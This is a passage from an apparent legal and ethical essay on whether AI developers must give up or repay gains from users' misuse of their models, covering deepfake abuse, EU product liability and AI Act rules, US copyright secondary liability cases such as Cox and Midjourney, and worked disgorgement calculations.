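The same figures suggest that Stability AI lost far more users than just those who wanted sexual images, most of which probably depicted nobody real. Kamachee and colleagues report 0.49 sexual variants for every ordinary variant of version 1 and 0.20 for version 2, which works out at about 76,000 ordinary variants of version 1 and about 900 of version 2. Other changes to the model may have put people off. But hobbyists tend to settle on one model because that is where the guides and add-ons are, so a developer that drives away some of them may lose the rest.

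If so, a developer can gain even from misusers who pay nothing, because they help build the community that attracts everyone else. This gain would be very hard to measure, since an investor impressed by millions of downloads probably didn't ask how many were for making fake nudes of actresses.

### Would the abuse have happened anyway?

A developer may reply that abusers would have used another model anyway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the usual form of this argument, that a release adds little "marginal risk" if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned this way about its own open-weight language model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company compared it with existing models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier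 releases because it could do so little after releasing the weights.

The argument can greatly reduce a duty to repair. Suppose 1,000 people each use a new free model to make abusive images of a different woman, and each woman loses $1,000. Without the new model, 800 of the abusers would have used an older one and 200 would have given up. By the causal test Couto uses, the developer made a difference to only 200 women, so it could owe at most $200,000 of the $1 million lost. Nobody could tell which 200, but the developer could pay all 1,000 women a fifth of their losses, much as Goodin and Barry's graduate pays 30% when he is 30% sure of the bribe.

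The answer then depends on how many abusers would have switched. Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and compare fake intimate images with pirated films and music. They cite research finding that legal sales rise by 11 to 14% when search engines remove links to pirated copies, even though determined users can still find them. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up as easily as casual pirates do.

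Civitai's ban is a partial test. Users saved more than 5,000 of the banned variants and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, which is a large reduction unless the saved files were the ones people used most. The problem may also have continued under less obvious names. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 models on the two sites with titles containing words that abusers often use as code. These words include "realistic" and "girl", so many of the models may be harmless.

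Abusers also seem to strongly prefer some models over others. Kamachee and colleagues looked at variants of open-weight video models on Civitai and on a site that archives its files. Mochi 1, from the company Genmo, accounted for 13.6% of the ordinary variants but only 0.7% of the sexual ones. Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 41% of the ordinary variants and 62% of the sexual ones.

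Stable Diffusion 2.0 is better evidence for the developer's side. Its filter probably prevented little abuse at the time, because abusers kept using version 1, which was still available. But the argument is weakest for the first developer to release such a model, because abusers have no open alternative yet. When Stability AI released version 1 in August 2022, the best comparable model was OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which people could use only through OpenAI's own service and its filters. Stability AI could say that somebody else would soon have released something similar, but its release still made the abuse start sooner.

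The argument also has a problem when two free models are equally useful to abusers. Each developer can say that abusers would have used the other's model, so by Couto's test neither developer made any difference. The same problem arises in law when two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house either fire would have destroyed. Courts commonly hold both people liable, since otherwise the owner could recover from neither.

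None of this gives a developer much reason to keep its gains. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job. Williams used the case to criticise utilitarianism, but it also applies here. If George accepts, he can truthfully say that the research would have gone ahead without him, but he would not have been paid without doing it.

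A developer is in George's position. Whether the 1,000 abusers would otherwise have gone to a rival or given up, the developer would not have had their attention or any fees they paid for its other products. So even if the harm would have happened anyway, the developer gained just as much from it. The beneficiary pays principle likewise applies to Couto's Jennifer, who gets the job because Betty was injured, even though Jennifer made no difference to the injury.

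A developer that wants to keep its gains has to argue that it would have made them anyway. If investors would have put in the same $50 million without the abusers' downloads, those downloads left the company no better off. This is quite plausible for most free models, and it is a better defence than pointing to competitors.

### Commercial supply in European law

Liability under EU law depends partly on whether a developer was doing business, but not on whether it gained from a particular misuse. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 that require manufacturers to compensate people for harm from defective products, even without proof of fault. Under its recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, software is a product however a company supplies it, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive will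 cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It therefore probably won't cover Stable Diffusion or the first Flux models.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. Software supplied at no charge can still be covered, because the definition of market supply includes commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". This wording appears in the Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, and remains in the final text. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial. Under the recitals, however, posting software on an open repository is not in itself commercial supply.

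It is unclear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model in order to sell something else. This seems commercial, but the recitals mention only a price or personal data as examples. Some developers may also lose the exclusion because their licences restrict use. A free and open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share the software, but Black Forest Labs forbids commercial use of its main downloadable version of Flux without a paid licence.

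Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer. This would cover a company that turned a free image model into a paid undressing app. It probably wouldn't cover a hobbyist who uploads a variant for free, because that isn't commercial supply. The original developer may remain liable unless it can show that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model.

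Unless product safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial only if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. Developers know that people adapt image models to depict real individuals. A developer that says so in its risk assessment may find it harder to pass responsibility to the fine-tuner, which would penalise it for being candid.

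Even against a commercial developer, many victims would have a weak claim. They would have to show that a model was defective because it did what an abuser asked. The Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a woman who was humiliated but not ill would get nothing. Compensation for a successful claim depends on the victim's loss, not the developer's profit, so in Heyward's terms commercial activity helps to decide who owes but not how much. The usual justification for considering commercial activity is that a business, unlike a volunteer, can insure itself and include the cost in its prices.

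The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, makes a similar distinction for a different purpose. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Free and open-source models are mostly exempt, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model or otherwise makes money from it, such as by selling technical support, although publishing it on an open repository doesn't count. A developer that loses the exemption has to produce more documentation, but doesn't have to compensate victims as a result.

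Fine-tuners seldom take on a developer's duties under the Act. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that they do so only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training a LoRA at home takes far less than that.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in July 2026 delayed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The amendments also added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). In a statement published in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, described them as bans on nudification apps and on using AI to create child abuse material. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so a company cannot make an undressing app legal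 by publishing it under an open licence. But a general image model that other people turn into such an app is presumably not a nudification app itself.

### When the free model does more harm

Suppose one developer sells access to an image model and earns $2,000 from 40,000 abusive images. Another gives its model away and gains nothing, even indirectly, while abusers make 4 million images with it. Under the beneficiary pays principle, the seller owes up to $2,000 and the other developer owes nothing, although its model was used to make a hundred times as many abusive images.

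This would be absurd if benefit were the only possible ground for a duty, but the developer of the free model may well be at fault. It knew it could never recall the model, so it had reason to take more care before releasing it. Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video models and found that only one mentioned filtering sexual material out of the training data, in a single sentence. The other developers may have done more than they reported, but a developer that did nothing could owe repair because it was at fault. A 2025 Arkansas law takes this approach, allowing the state's attorney general to sue the developer of an image tool used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards, whether or not it profited.

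It seems much less strange that the developer owes nothing if it was a university laboratory that took every reasonable precaution. The abusers still owe their victims, and the seller's $2,000 did not measure the harm its model did.

A rule that counted only fees as commercial benefit would encourage companies to release models for free to avoid paying for misuse, while benefiting in other ways. The European test of commercial activity is better in this respect because courts could apply it to a company that gives away a model to win customers for its paid products, even if the company has not yet made a profit.

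## Copyright law: when profit from users' infringement creates liability

Under US copyright law, profiting from users' infringement can help make a company liable for it. The EU's product liability rules, by contrast, don't require a victim to show that the developer gained from the misuse. US courts hold a company vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. Judges developed this rule, which isn't in the Copyright Act, from the older principle that employers are responsible for what their employees do at work.

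### Dance halls, landlords and a flea market

By the 1930s, American courts held dance-hall owners liable when bands played songs without permission, because the owners controlled the hall and the music brought in a paying audience. They did not hold a landlord liable for a tenant's infringing copies if he charged a fixed rent and had no knowledge or control of what the tenant sold.

In 1963 a federal appeals court in New York held the department store chain H.L. Green liable for bootleg records sold in its stores, even though the chain didn't know they were bootlegs. An outside business sold the records, but H.L. Green took 10 or 12% of the receipts and could dismiss the sellers' staff. The court thought the result neither harsh nor unfair, because the chain had the power to stop the sales and obviously profited from them.

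In *Fonovisa Inc. v. Cherry Auction Inc* (Schroeder, 1996), the Ninth Circuit, which later decided the *Reddit* case, applied these cases to a flea market in Fresno, California. Vendors paid the operator, Cherry Auction, a low daily rent, and customers paid it for admission, parking and food. In 1991 the sheriff's department allegedly seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings at the market, and a year later it found vendors selling more. Fonovisa, which owned rights to Latin music recordings, sued the operator.

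Cherry Auction argued that it was like a landlord, since it took no commission on the counterfeits. Schroeder disagreed. Cherry Auction had control because it patrolled the market and could exclude any vendor for any reason. It also benefited directly, because the cheap counterfeits were a "draw" for customers, who paid for admission and parking. The case had not gone to trial, so the court decided only that Fonovisa's allegations, if true, would make Cherry Auction liable.

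The draw test fits AI companies well, because much of what they gain from misuse is attention. If people come to an image generator to infringe and then subscribe, a court can count their subscriptions as a benefit without linking each image to a payment.

### Cox and the flat monthly fee

It is harder to say how closely the money must depend on the infringement. Napster, an early file-sharing service, benefited directly from piracy because pirated songs attracted the users on whom its future revenue depended. AOL gave subscribers access to a forum where people posted infringing material, but it was not liable because nobody could show that customers had joined for that material or left when AOL blocked it. The Fourth Circuit concluded from such cases in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications* (2024) that the infringement must have caused the financial benefit.

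Cox sells internet access to about six million homes and businesses. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for breaking its rules and more than 600,000 for not paying. A jury found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement and awarded the record companies $1 billion for 10,017 infringed works.

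The trial judge thought Cox had profited by keeping infringers as customers to continue collecting their fees. The Fourth Circuit rejected this because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) quotes the court's observation that Cox would have received the same fees "even if all of its subscribers stopped infringing". The record companies also pointed out that file sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic and that the subscribers with the most infringement notices paid higher fees. The court replied that people also buy fast connections to stream films and play games.

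The trial judge and the Fourth Circuit measured Cox's gain against different baselines. Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month and downloads pirated songs. The Fourth Circuit's baseline was the same subscriber without the piracy. He would probably keep his connection, so Cox gains nothing from the downloads. The trial judge's baseline was a closed account, and compared with that, Cox gains $100 a month by tolerating him. The Fourth Circuit's baseline seems the right one for deciding what the infringement itself brought in. The $100 is a gain from Cox's inaction, much as the money a developer saves on safeguards is a gain from its own omission.

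Charging a flat fee isn't always a defence. A 1998 Senate report, which the Fourth Circuit quoted, says such fees can count as profit from infringement if "the value of the service lies in providing access to infringing material".

The record companies asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, but the Court declined. Sony Music Entertainment's *Reply Brief* (2024) argues that any definition of a draw that covers the flea market also covers Cox. But hardly anyone buys an internet connection just to pirate music. Fonovisa also only had to make plausible allegations, while the record companies had presented their evidence at a twelve-day trial.

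### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court did agree to hear Cox's own appeal, which concerned contributory liability. Courts impose contributory liability for helping an infringer, whether or not the helper profits. On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven of them held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

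The Fourth Circuit had inferred intent partly from evidence that Cox kept known infringers because it didn't want to lose their fees. After the Supreme Court's decision, wanting to keep that revenue doesn't make a company contributorily liable unless it also encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, thought this went too far. In her example, a shop could sell an internet connection to a man who says his last provider cut him off for piracy, without becoming liable for his infringement.

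Pasternak would presumably say that the shop shouldn't take his money, and the majority didn't deny this. It was reluctant to extend liability beyond the Court's earlier cases because Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to make one party liable for another's wrong. That reason concerns who should make the law and has little bearing on what a decent shopkeeper would do.

The justices did not rule on vicarious liability, so the Fourth Circuit's decision on flat fees stands. That decision binds only the federal courts in five states, from Maryland to South Carolina. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely more on vicarious liability now that contributory liability is so hard to prove.

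### Profit as evidence of intent

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court had used profit for a different purpose. Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that, unlike Napster's, worked without a central index. The Ninth Circuit held in 2004 that the companies weren't vicariously liable because they couldn't supervise their users without an index, though nobody disputed that they earned advertising revenue from infringement.

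The Supreme Court instead ruled against the companies on the ground of inducement. Ochoa explains that the Court relied on three kinds of evidence that the companies wanted people to infringe: they had pursued Napster's former users, had not tried to filter out pirated files, and sold advertisements that earned more as use of the software grew. The Court added that the advertising revenue would not have been enough by itself.

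The operator's profit was part of what made it liable in *Fonovisa*, whereas in *Grokster* profit only helped to show what the companies intended. A company that earned nothing could still be liable for inducement, for example if it gave away an image model and advertised it as a way to make unlicensed Disney pictures. Virginia and Baltimore use xAI's commercial motives much as profit was used in *Grokster*, to suggest that the company wanted the traffic permissiveness would bring.

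### Disney and Universal against Midjourney

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (11 June 2025) calls Midjourney's image generator a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. A subscriber who types a simple request for Darth Vader or the Minions gets a detailed picture to download. The studios say that they asked Midjourney to stop or add filters and that it ignored them. Warner Bros. has since brought a similar suit, which the court is hearing together with theirs.

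The studios' main claim is that Midjourney itself infringes, both by training on their films and by producing the pictures. If a court agrees, the wrongdoer is Midjourney rather than a third party, just as it would be xAI if Baltimore is right that Grok created its images. Vicarious liability matters if a court decides that the users make the pictures. The studios would then also have to show that those users infringed. Midjourney might answer that a parent who puts Elsa on a birthday card is making fair use of the character, which the law allows without permission.

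The complaint alleges that Midjourney made $300 million in 2024. According to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, its 2023 revenue was about $200 million. Neither figure shows how much came from infringement, since people also use Midjourney for landscapes, logos and their own characters. Midjourney sells subscriptions in tiers, but so did Cox, and the Fourth Circuit wanted evidence that customers paid more in order to infringe.

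The studios have better evidence in their allegation that Midjourney used their characters to promote its service. According to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, they claim that Midjourney displays pictures of the characters to win new customers and persuade existing ones to upgrade. Companies usually advertise with what they expect to attract people, so if the allegation is true, Midjourney probably thought the characters would attract customers, though it could have been wrong.

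Suppose Midjourney has a million subscribers who each pay $10 a month. Some 300,000 of them have asked for a studio's character, but only 20,000 would cancel if Midjourney refused such requests. The characters then bring in $200,000 a month, or 2% of revenue. The other 280,000 are like Cox's subscribers, who infringed but would have paid anyway. In the AOL case, the Ninth Circuit said that a draw need not be substantial, so 2% might be enough to make Midjourney liable. The studios could look for the 20,000 in records of what subscribers typed before they joined, upgraded or left. A filter would test this more directly, because Midjourney could see how many people cancelled after it started refusing the requests.

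Midjourney's control is easier to establish. Cox couldn't tell which member of a household was downloading songs, and could do little except cut off the whole household. Midjourney receives each request and produces each picture, and according to the complaint it already blocks some violence and nudity. It could also close accounts. Filtering prompts for characters' names would miss some cases, since, as Sterne Kessler notes, the model can allegedly produce a protected character even when the user doesn't name it. But Midjourney could also check the finished pictures, and the studios' most famous characters are easy to recognise. It would be much harder to protect an obscure illustrator whose drawings no filter had been trained to spot.

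In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to rule against the studios on contributory infringement because of the *Cox* decision. The studios replied that the motion does not address their vicarious liability theory, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). They also said they had alleged plenty of evidence of inducement. Midjourney answered that none of it was "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

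The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). On 29 September, a magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the data it used to train several versions of its models. The data should help with the claim about training, but it won't show why people subscribe to Midjourney.

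### Other suits against AI developers

In May 2026, two months after *Cox*, a judge in the federal trial court hearing the Midjourney case refused to dismiss a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge found both the direct and the secondary claims plausible.

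Other copyright owners have dropped secondary liability claims. The New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August the judge refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory infringement, because they hadn't shown good cause for changing their complaints so late. Music publishers also dropped vicarious claims against Anthropic over song lyrics in Claude's answers, according to the music business site AI Musicpreneur, which relays a report by Digital Music News. *Cox* didn't require this, but the publishers may have doubted that they could prove many people pay for Claude to get lyrics.

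A contributory infringement claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA survived because it concerned specific programs rather than a general AI service. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that NVIDIA sells a toolkit for building language models, which allegedly included small programs that downloaded The Pile, a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books, and prepared it for training. The court considered those programs separately from the rest of the toolkit, which has many lawful uses. A developer could face a similar argument if it added a special feature for misuse to an otherwise ordinary model.

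None of these rulings settles whether an AI developer profits directly from its users' infringement.

### Does this law support a duty based on benefit?

H.L. Green's case looks like a good precedent for the beneficiary pays principle. The court held the chain liable partly because it had profited from the bootlegs, even though it didn't know about them. Benefit also matters when control stays the same. If a church let the dance-hall band play the same songs in its hall and gained nothing from the performance, it would not be vicariously liable, even though it could have stopped the music as easily as the dance hall could.

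But *Grokster* shows that benefit isn't enough. The software companies earned money from infringement, yet the Ninth Circuit found no vicarious liability because they couldn't supervise the users. Fullinwider's homeowner and Couto's Jennifer had no control over the wrongs that benefited them, so they would owe nothing under this rule. The rule also isn't designed to take away gains, since a vicariously liable company may owe damages far larger than its profit, whereas Butt would limit what an innocent beneficiary owes to its net gain.

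Two reasons better explain why courts combine benefit with control, and neither assumes that the money itself is tainted. A business that profits from an activity it supervises can fairly bear the losses too, as employers do. And because ignorance is no defence, the business gains nothing by ignoring infringement. These reasons support a duty to police any activity that a business both runs and profits from.

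This doesn't refute the beneficiary pays principle. As with Hume's repairs, one can think that Grokster should have given up its advertising revenue without wanting courts to hold every beneficiary liable. But anyone who cites vicarious liability in support of the principle has to explain why courts require control as well as profit.

Under the draw test, it is no defense that the harm would have happened anyway. Cherry Auction could not have escaped liability by proving that the counterfeiters would otherwise have rented stalls at another market, because the test was whether the counterfeits brought Cherry Auction revenue.

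Copyright law gives no remedy to the victims of a romance scam, though it may help some of the women whose pictures people altered with AI. The person who takes a photograph usually owns the copyright, so a woman who took her own picture might be able to sue the user for copying it. She might also be able to sue the developer if such edits drew customers to its service. In the US she would normally have to register the photograph before suing, and few people register their selfies.

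If courts applied the same rule to other kinds of misuse, a developer that sells access to a scam ring, or charges an app for each abusive image, would often meet both conditions for vicarious liability. But the developer of an open-weight model would escape that liability because it couldn't control the misuse, even if the misuse helped make the model popular. Grokster and StreamCast tried to avoid liability by building software they couldn't supervise, and a developer could choose an open release for the same reason. The Supreme Court ruled against the two companies because they had courted Napster's users. If a developer released its model without courting people likely to misuse it, there would be no such evidence, and victims would have to show that the release itself was careless.

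## Working out how much a developer would have to give up

A court that made a developer give up its gain from misuse would have to calculate that gain. Courts already make such calculations when they order disgorgement from fraudsters, dishonest company directors and trespassers. These people have done wrong themselves, so the cases can't show that an innocent developer owes anything. But in deciding them, courts have dealt with practical questions that philosophers mostly leave open, such as which costs a company may deduct and how closely the money must be connected to the wrong.

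### What US courts take from wrongdoers

Charles Liu and Xin Wang raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a cancer clinic but never built it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, persuaded a court to make them pay back almost the whole sum. In *Liu v. SEC*, the Supreme Court held that the SEC can seek this kind of repayment, called disgorgement, but only of a wrongdoer's net profits. The award must also be "for (although not necessarily to) victims", according to WilmerHale's *Liu v. SEC* (2020).

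Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that "courts must deduct legitimate expenses before ordering disgorgement", the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. But a business whose entire profit comes from wrongdoing cannot deduct improper expenses such as the fraudsters' own salaries. A general image service could therefore deduct its computing costs, but the founder of an app that only undressed people probably couldn't deduct his pay. According to a leading summary of US law, which Schulp quotes in *Liu v. SEC*, such remedies aim to remove the profit from wrongdoing while avoiding a penalty as far as possible.

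In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, decided on 4 June 2026, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court ruled that the victims need not also have lost money. Ongkaruck Sripetch ran fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. In some of the schemes, he and his associates bought shares, promoted the company, and sold when the price rose. The SEC sought more than $4.1 million from him. The Court rejected his argument that, because the SEC had no evidence of financial losses, there were no victims to receive the money.

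Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on older cases in which someone gained by violating another person's rights without causing that person a loss. In one, a man in Kentucky opened a cave to tourists, although about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour couldn't reach the cave from his own property, but the court awarded him a third of the profits. Gorsuch reasoned that when a wrong makes one person richer and nobody poorer, a court can return only one of the two parties to their earlier position. It can take the profit or let the wrongdoer keep it, and courts have traditionally taken it.

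The cave case gives some legal support to Bazargan-Forward's view that a woman has a claim when someone buys a fake nude picture of her, even if she loses no money. But the man who ran the cave tours was himself the trespasser, so the corresponding defendant is the user who made the picture, or perhaps the app that sold it, unless the developer also violated the woman's rights.

Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Holds SEC Need Not Prove Investor Losses to Obtain Disgorgement* stresses that the SEC must still connect the money to the violation it has charged, and cannot include gains from "the independent actions of third parties". If a developer has committed no violation, a court has nothing to connect its fees to. US courts do sometimes recover the proceeds of a fraud from innocent people who gave nothing in return for them, such as a fraudster's wife with his takings in her bank account.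 A developer that supplied computing at its ordinary price has a much better claim to keep what it received.

### The English rule for people who help

A developer that knowingly keeps serving a scam ring resembles someone who helps a dishonest employee. The leading English case on such helpers, *Novoship v. Mikhaylyuk* (2014), concerned a manager who arranged charters for his employer's ships and took bribes. His associate Nikitin knew about the corruption and chartered several of the ships through him at about the market rate. Shipping rates then rose sharply, and Nikitin made roughly $109 million by rechartering the ships to others.

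The Court of Appeal held that helpers can in principle be made to give up their profits, but it let Nikitin keep his. He would not have made the money without the charters, but the court thought that connection too weak. Dowley recounts in *When will a briber have to disgorge his profits?* that the judges called the charters "merely the occasion" for the profit and the unexpected change in the market its "real or effective cause". They added that taking all the profit would be out of proportion to what Nikitin had done, partly because the shipowners had chosen fixed rates to avoid market risk.

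Dowley objects that people usually pay bribes to get a chance of making money, so this test will let many of them keep what they make. Whayman (2017), in *Equitable allowances or restitutionary measures for dishonest assistance and knowing receipt*, finds the judgment inconsistent because the court justified the remedy as a way to deter people from helping with such dishonesty, but then adopted tests so generous to helpers that the remedy will rarely be available. Whayman also thinks the judges overlooked that they could divide the profit, and so faced a choice between taking all of it and taking none.

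Even the *Novoship* test would cover fees a developer received from a scam ring it knowingly served. Whayman considers it fairly clear that a fee for helping is a profit from the help. The test would protect a developer more if misuse made its product famous and the developer then prospered because the whole AI market was booming. The misuse would have given the developer an opportunity, as the charters gave Nikitin one, but the boom would explain most of the profit.

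English courts also distinguish the helper's profit from the main wrongdoer's. A developer that helped a romance scam would not have to give up the scammers' takings, but it might still owe a large sum as compensation. In the UK Supreme Court case *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd* (2025), a company director had secretly bought three of his company's hotels through a friend, Stevens, and resold them at a huge profit. That profit legally belonged to the company from the moment he received it. Stevens dishonestly helped him spend it, so the court ruled four to one that Stevens must pay £102 million for the company's loss, regardless of how much he had made himself. The dissenting judge thought this effectively made Stevens hand over another man's profits.

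### A worked example

Suppose an image service gains 400,000 subscribers at $8 a month after word spreads that it will undress people in photographs, which its terms forbid. A tenth of them came for this and leave when the company blocks it three months later. The rest wanted other features and would have joined anyway. The company's gain from the misuse is then

gain = new subscribers × share who came for the misuse × months they stayed × (monthly price − monthly cost of serving one subscriber)

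The 40,000 misusers each paid $8 a month for three months, a total of $960,000. If computing and payment charges cost the company $5 a month for each of them, it spent $600,000 serving them and gained $360,000.

If the misusers made pictures of 100,000 people, disgorgement would give each victim $3.60. Repairing the harm by getting pictures removed, replacing lost wages and paying for counselling might cost an average of $2,000 a person, or $200 million altogether.

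The share of subscribers who came for the misuse is the hardest number to establish, and the gain rises and falls in proportion to it:

| Share who came for the misuse | Revenue from them | Net gain | Net gain per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $96,000 | $36,000 | $0.36 |
| 5% | $480,000 | $180,000 | $1.80 |
| 10% | $960,000 | $360,000 | $3.60 |
| 25% | $2.4 million | $900,000 | $9 |
| 100% | $9.6 million | $3.6 million | $36 |

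Even if every new subscriber had joined to abuse the service, the company's gain would cover less than 2% of the cost of repair. If only 10% had, those misusers would have to keep subscribing for about 139 years before the company had earned enough to cover it. A dispute over the share of misusers would therefore matter a great deal to the company but hardly at all to a victim. Better accounting can't close the gap between the company's gain and the cost of repair, because misusers pay very little for something that does other people great harm.

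The company's records could narrow the range. Suppose 60,000 of the new subscribers asked for a banned picture in their first week, and 24,000 of those cancelled within a month of the block. The larger group includes people who tried the feature out of curiosity but would have subscribed anyway, while the smaller one leaves out misusers who forgot to cancel. If we again assume three months' fees, the gain would be between $216,000 and $540,000. In SEC cases, US courts generally accept a reasonable approximation unless the defendant shows that it is wrong. That seems fair here too, since only the company has the records.

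The length of stay matters as much as the share. Suppose 10,000 of the 40,000 misusers keep subscribing for another 21 months after the block, to make birthday cards and logos. They bring in a further $630,000 after costs, which nearly triples the gain. The company would not have had these customers without the misuse, but what they now pay for is harmless. Whayman describes two limits that legal scholars would place on how much of such later gains a wrongdoer must give up. Peter Birks proposed taking only what came directly from the wrong, which would leave the $630,000 with the company. James Edelman would have innocent wrongdoers give up only profits of a kind they could reasonably have foreseen, and would apply no such limit to deliberate wrongdoers. A subscription business can easily foresee that some customers will stay, so under Edelman's rule it would probably owe the $630,000 as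 well.

### Developers that lose money

The invented company earns $3 a month on each subscriber, but a real developer may lose money overall. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), and its adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion*, 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received.

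If the image service had the same ratio of costs to revenue, and a court let it deduct a proportionate share of all its costs, it could subtract about $2 million from the $960,000 it received from misusers. The calculation would then show a loss of more than $1 million on them, and the service would owe nothing. Under this method, no company with an overall loss would be treated as having gained from misuse, however much the misusers paid.

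That result comes from deducting the wrong costs. The company would have paid for its offices, its researchers and the training of its next model whether or not the misusers subscribed. Serving them added only $600,000 to its costs. They left the company $360,000 better off, because its loss would have been that much larger without them. A man with large debts who receives $100 from a theft is likewise $100 better off. A court that followed this reasoning would deduct only the costs that misusers added, regardless of losses elsewhere in the business.

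The amount is harder to work out when a developer sells below the cost of serving its customers. If each subscriber paid $8 a month but used $10 of computing, the 40,000 misusers would have cost the company $240,000 over three months. It would then have no net profit to disgorge, and an innocent developer would owe nothing under Butt's rule. But companies that sell below cost generally do so to win users, and misuse brought this one 40,000. One could value them at what the company normally spends to attract a subscriber. If it spends $20 on advertising for each one, that gives $800,000, which is too high because people who leave after three months are worth less than ordinary customers. The same method could be used to value free users, who pay no fees.

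### Revenue, company value and saved costs

A simpler approach would be to take all $960,000 that the misusers paid. Nobody would have to argue about costs, and a company that made a loss would still have to pay. But the company would end up $600,000 worse off than if the misuse had never happened, which would penalise an innocent developer. That would be easier to justify if the developer knew what it was selling, but under *Liu* courts generally can't order it as disgorgement, so a legislature would have to authorise it as a fine. Virginia and Oregon, which want Musk's companies to return their gains from any violations, may have to say whether they mean revenue or profit.

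Measuring the benefit by company value gives much larger figures. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, roughly 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The image service's $960,000 in three months is $3.84 million a year. If investors valued that revenue at the same multiple, the misuse would have added about $120 million to the company's value, over 300 times its net profit from the misusers.

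This figure isn't credible as a gain. Investors pay for revenue they expect to last, and these customers left after three months. Much of any AI company's value also depends on general enthusiasm for AI, which the court in *Novoship* would presumably have treated like the rise in shipping rates. Company value becomes relevant if the owners sell shares while the misuse is inflating the number of users. If they sell $500 million of shares for 1% more than investors would otherwise have paid, they receive about $5 million extra. But that money came from the new investors, who may have a claim to it themselves.

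Counting saved costs requires deciding what the developer should have spent. Suppose a filter that would have blocked the misuse costs $2 million a year, and a developer went six months without it before adding it. The developer saved $1 million and made $360,000 from misusers that it would not have made with the filter, so it gained $1.36 million by leaving the filter out. If a court took only the $360,000, the developer would still be $1 million ahead, and other companies could conclude that leaving out safeguards is profitable.

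Whayman notes that English courts are sceptical of claims to saved costs. American courts have sometimes allowed them. In one case Gorsuch cites, an egg business in Washington state used another man's egg-washing machine without permission while he had no use for it. The business gained mostly by saving the wages it would have paid to have the eggs washed by hand, and the court made it pay him for that saving.

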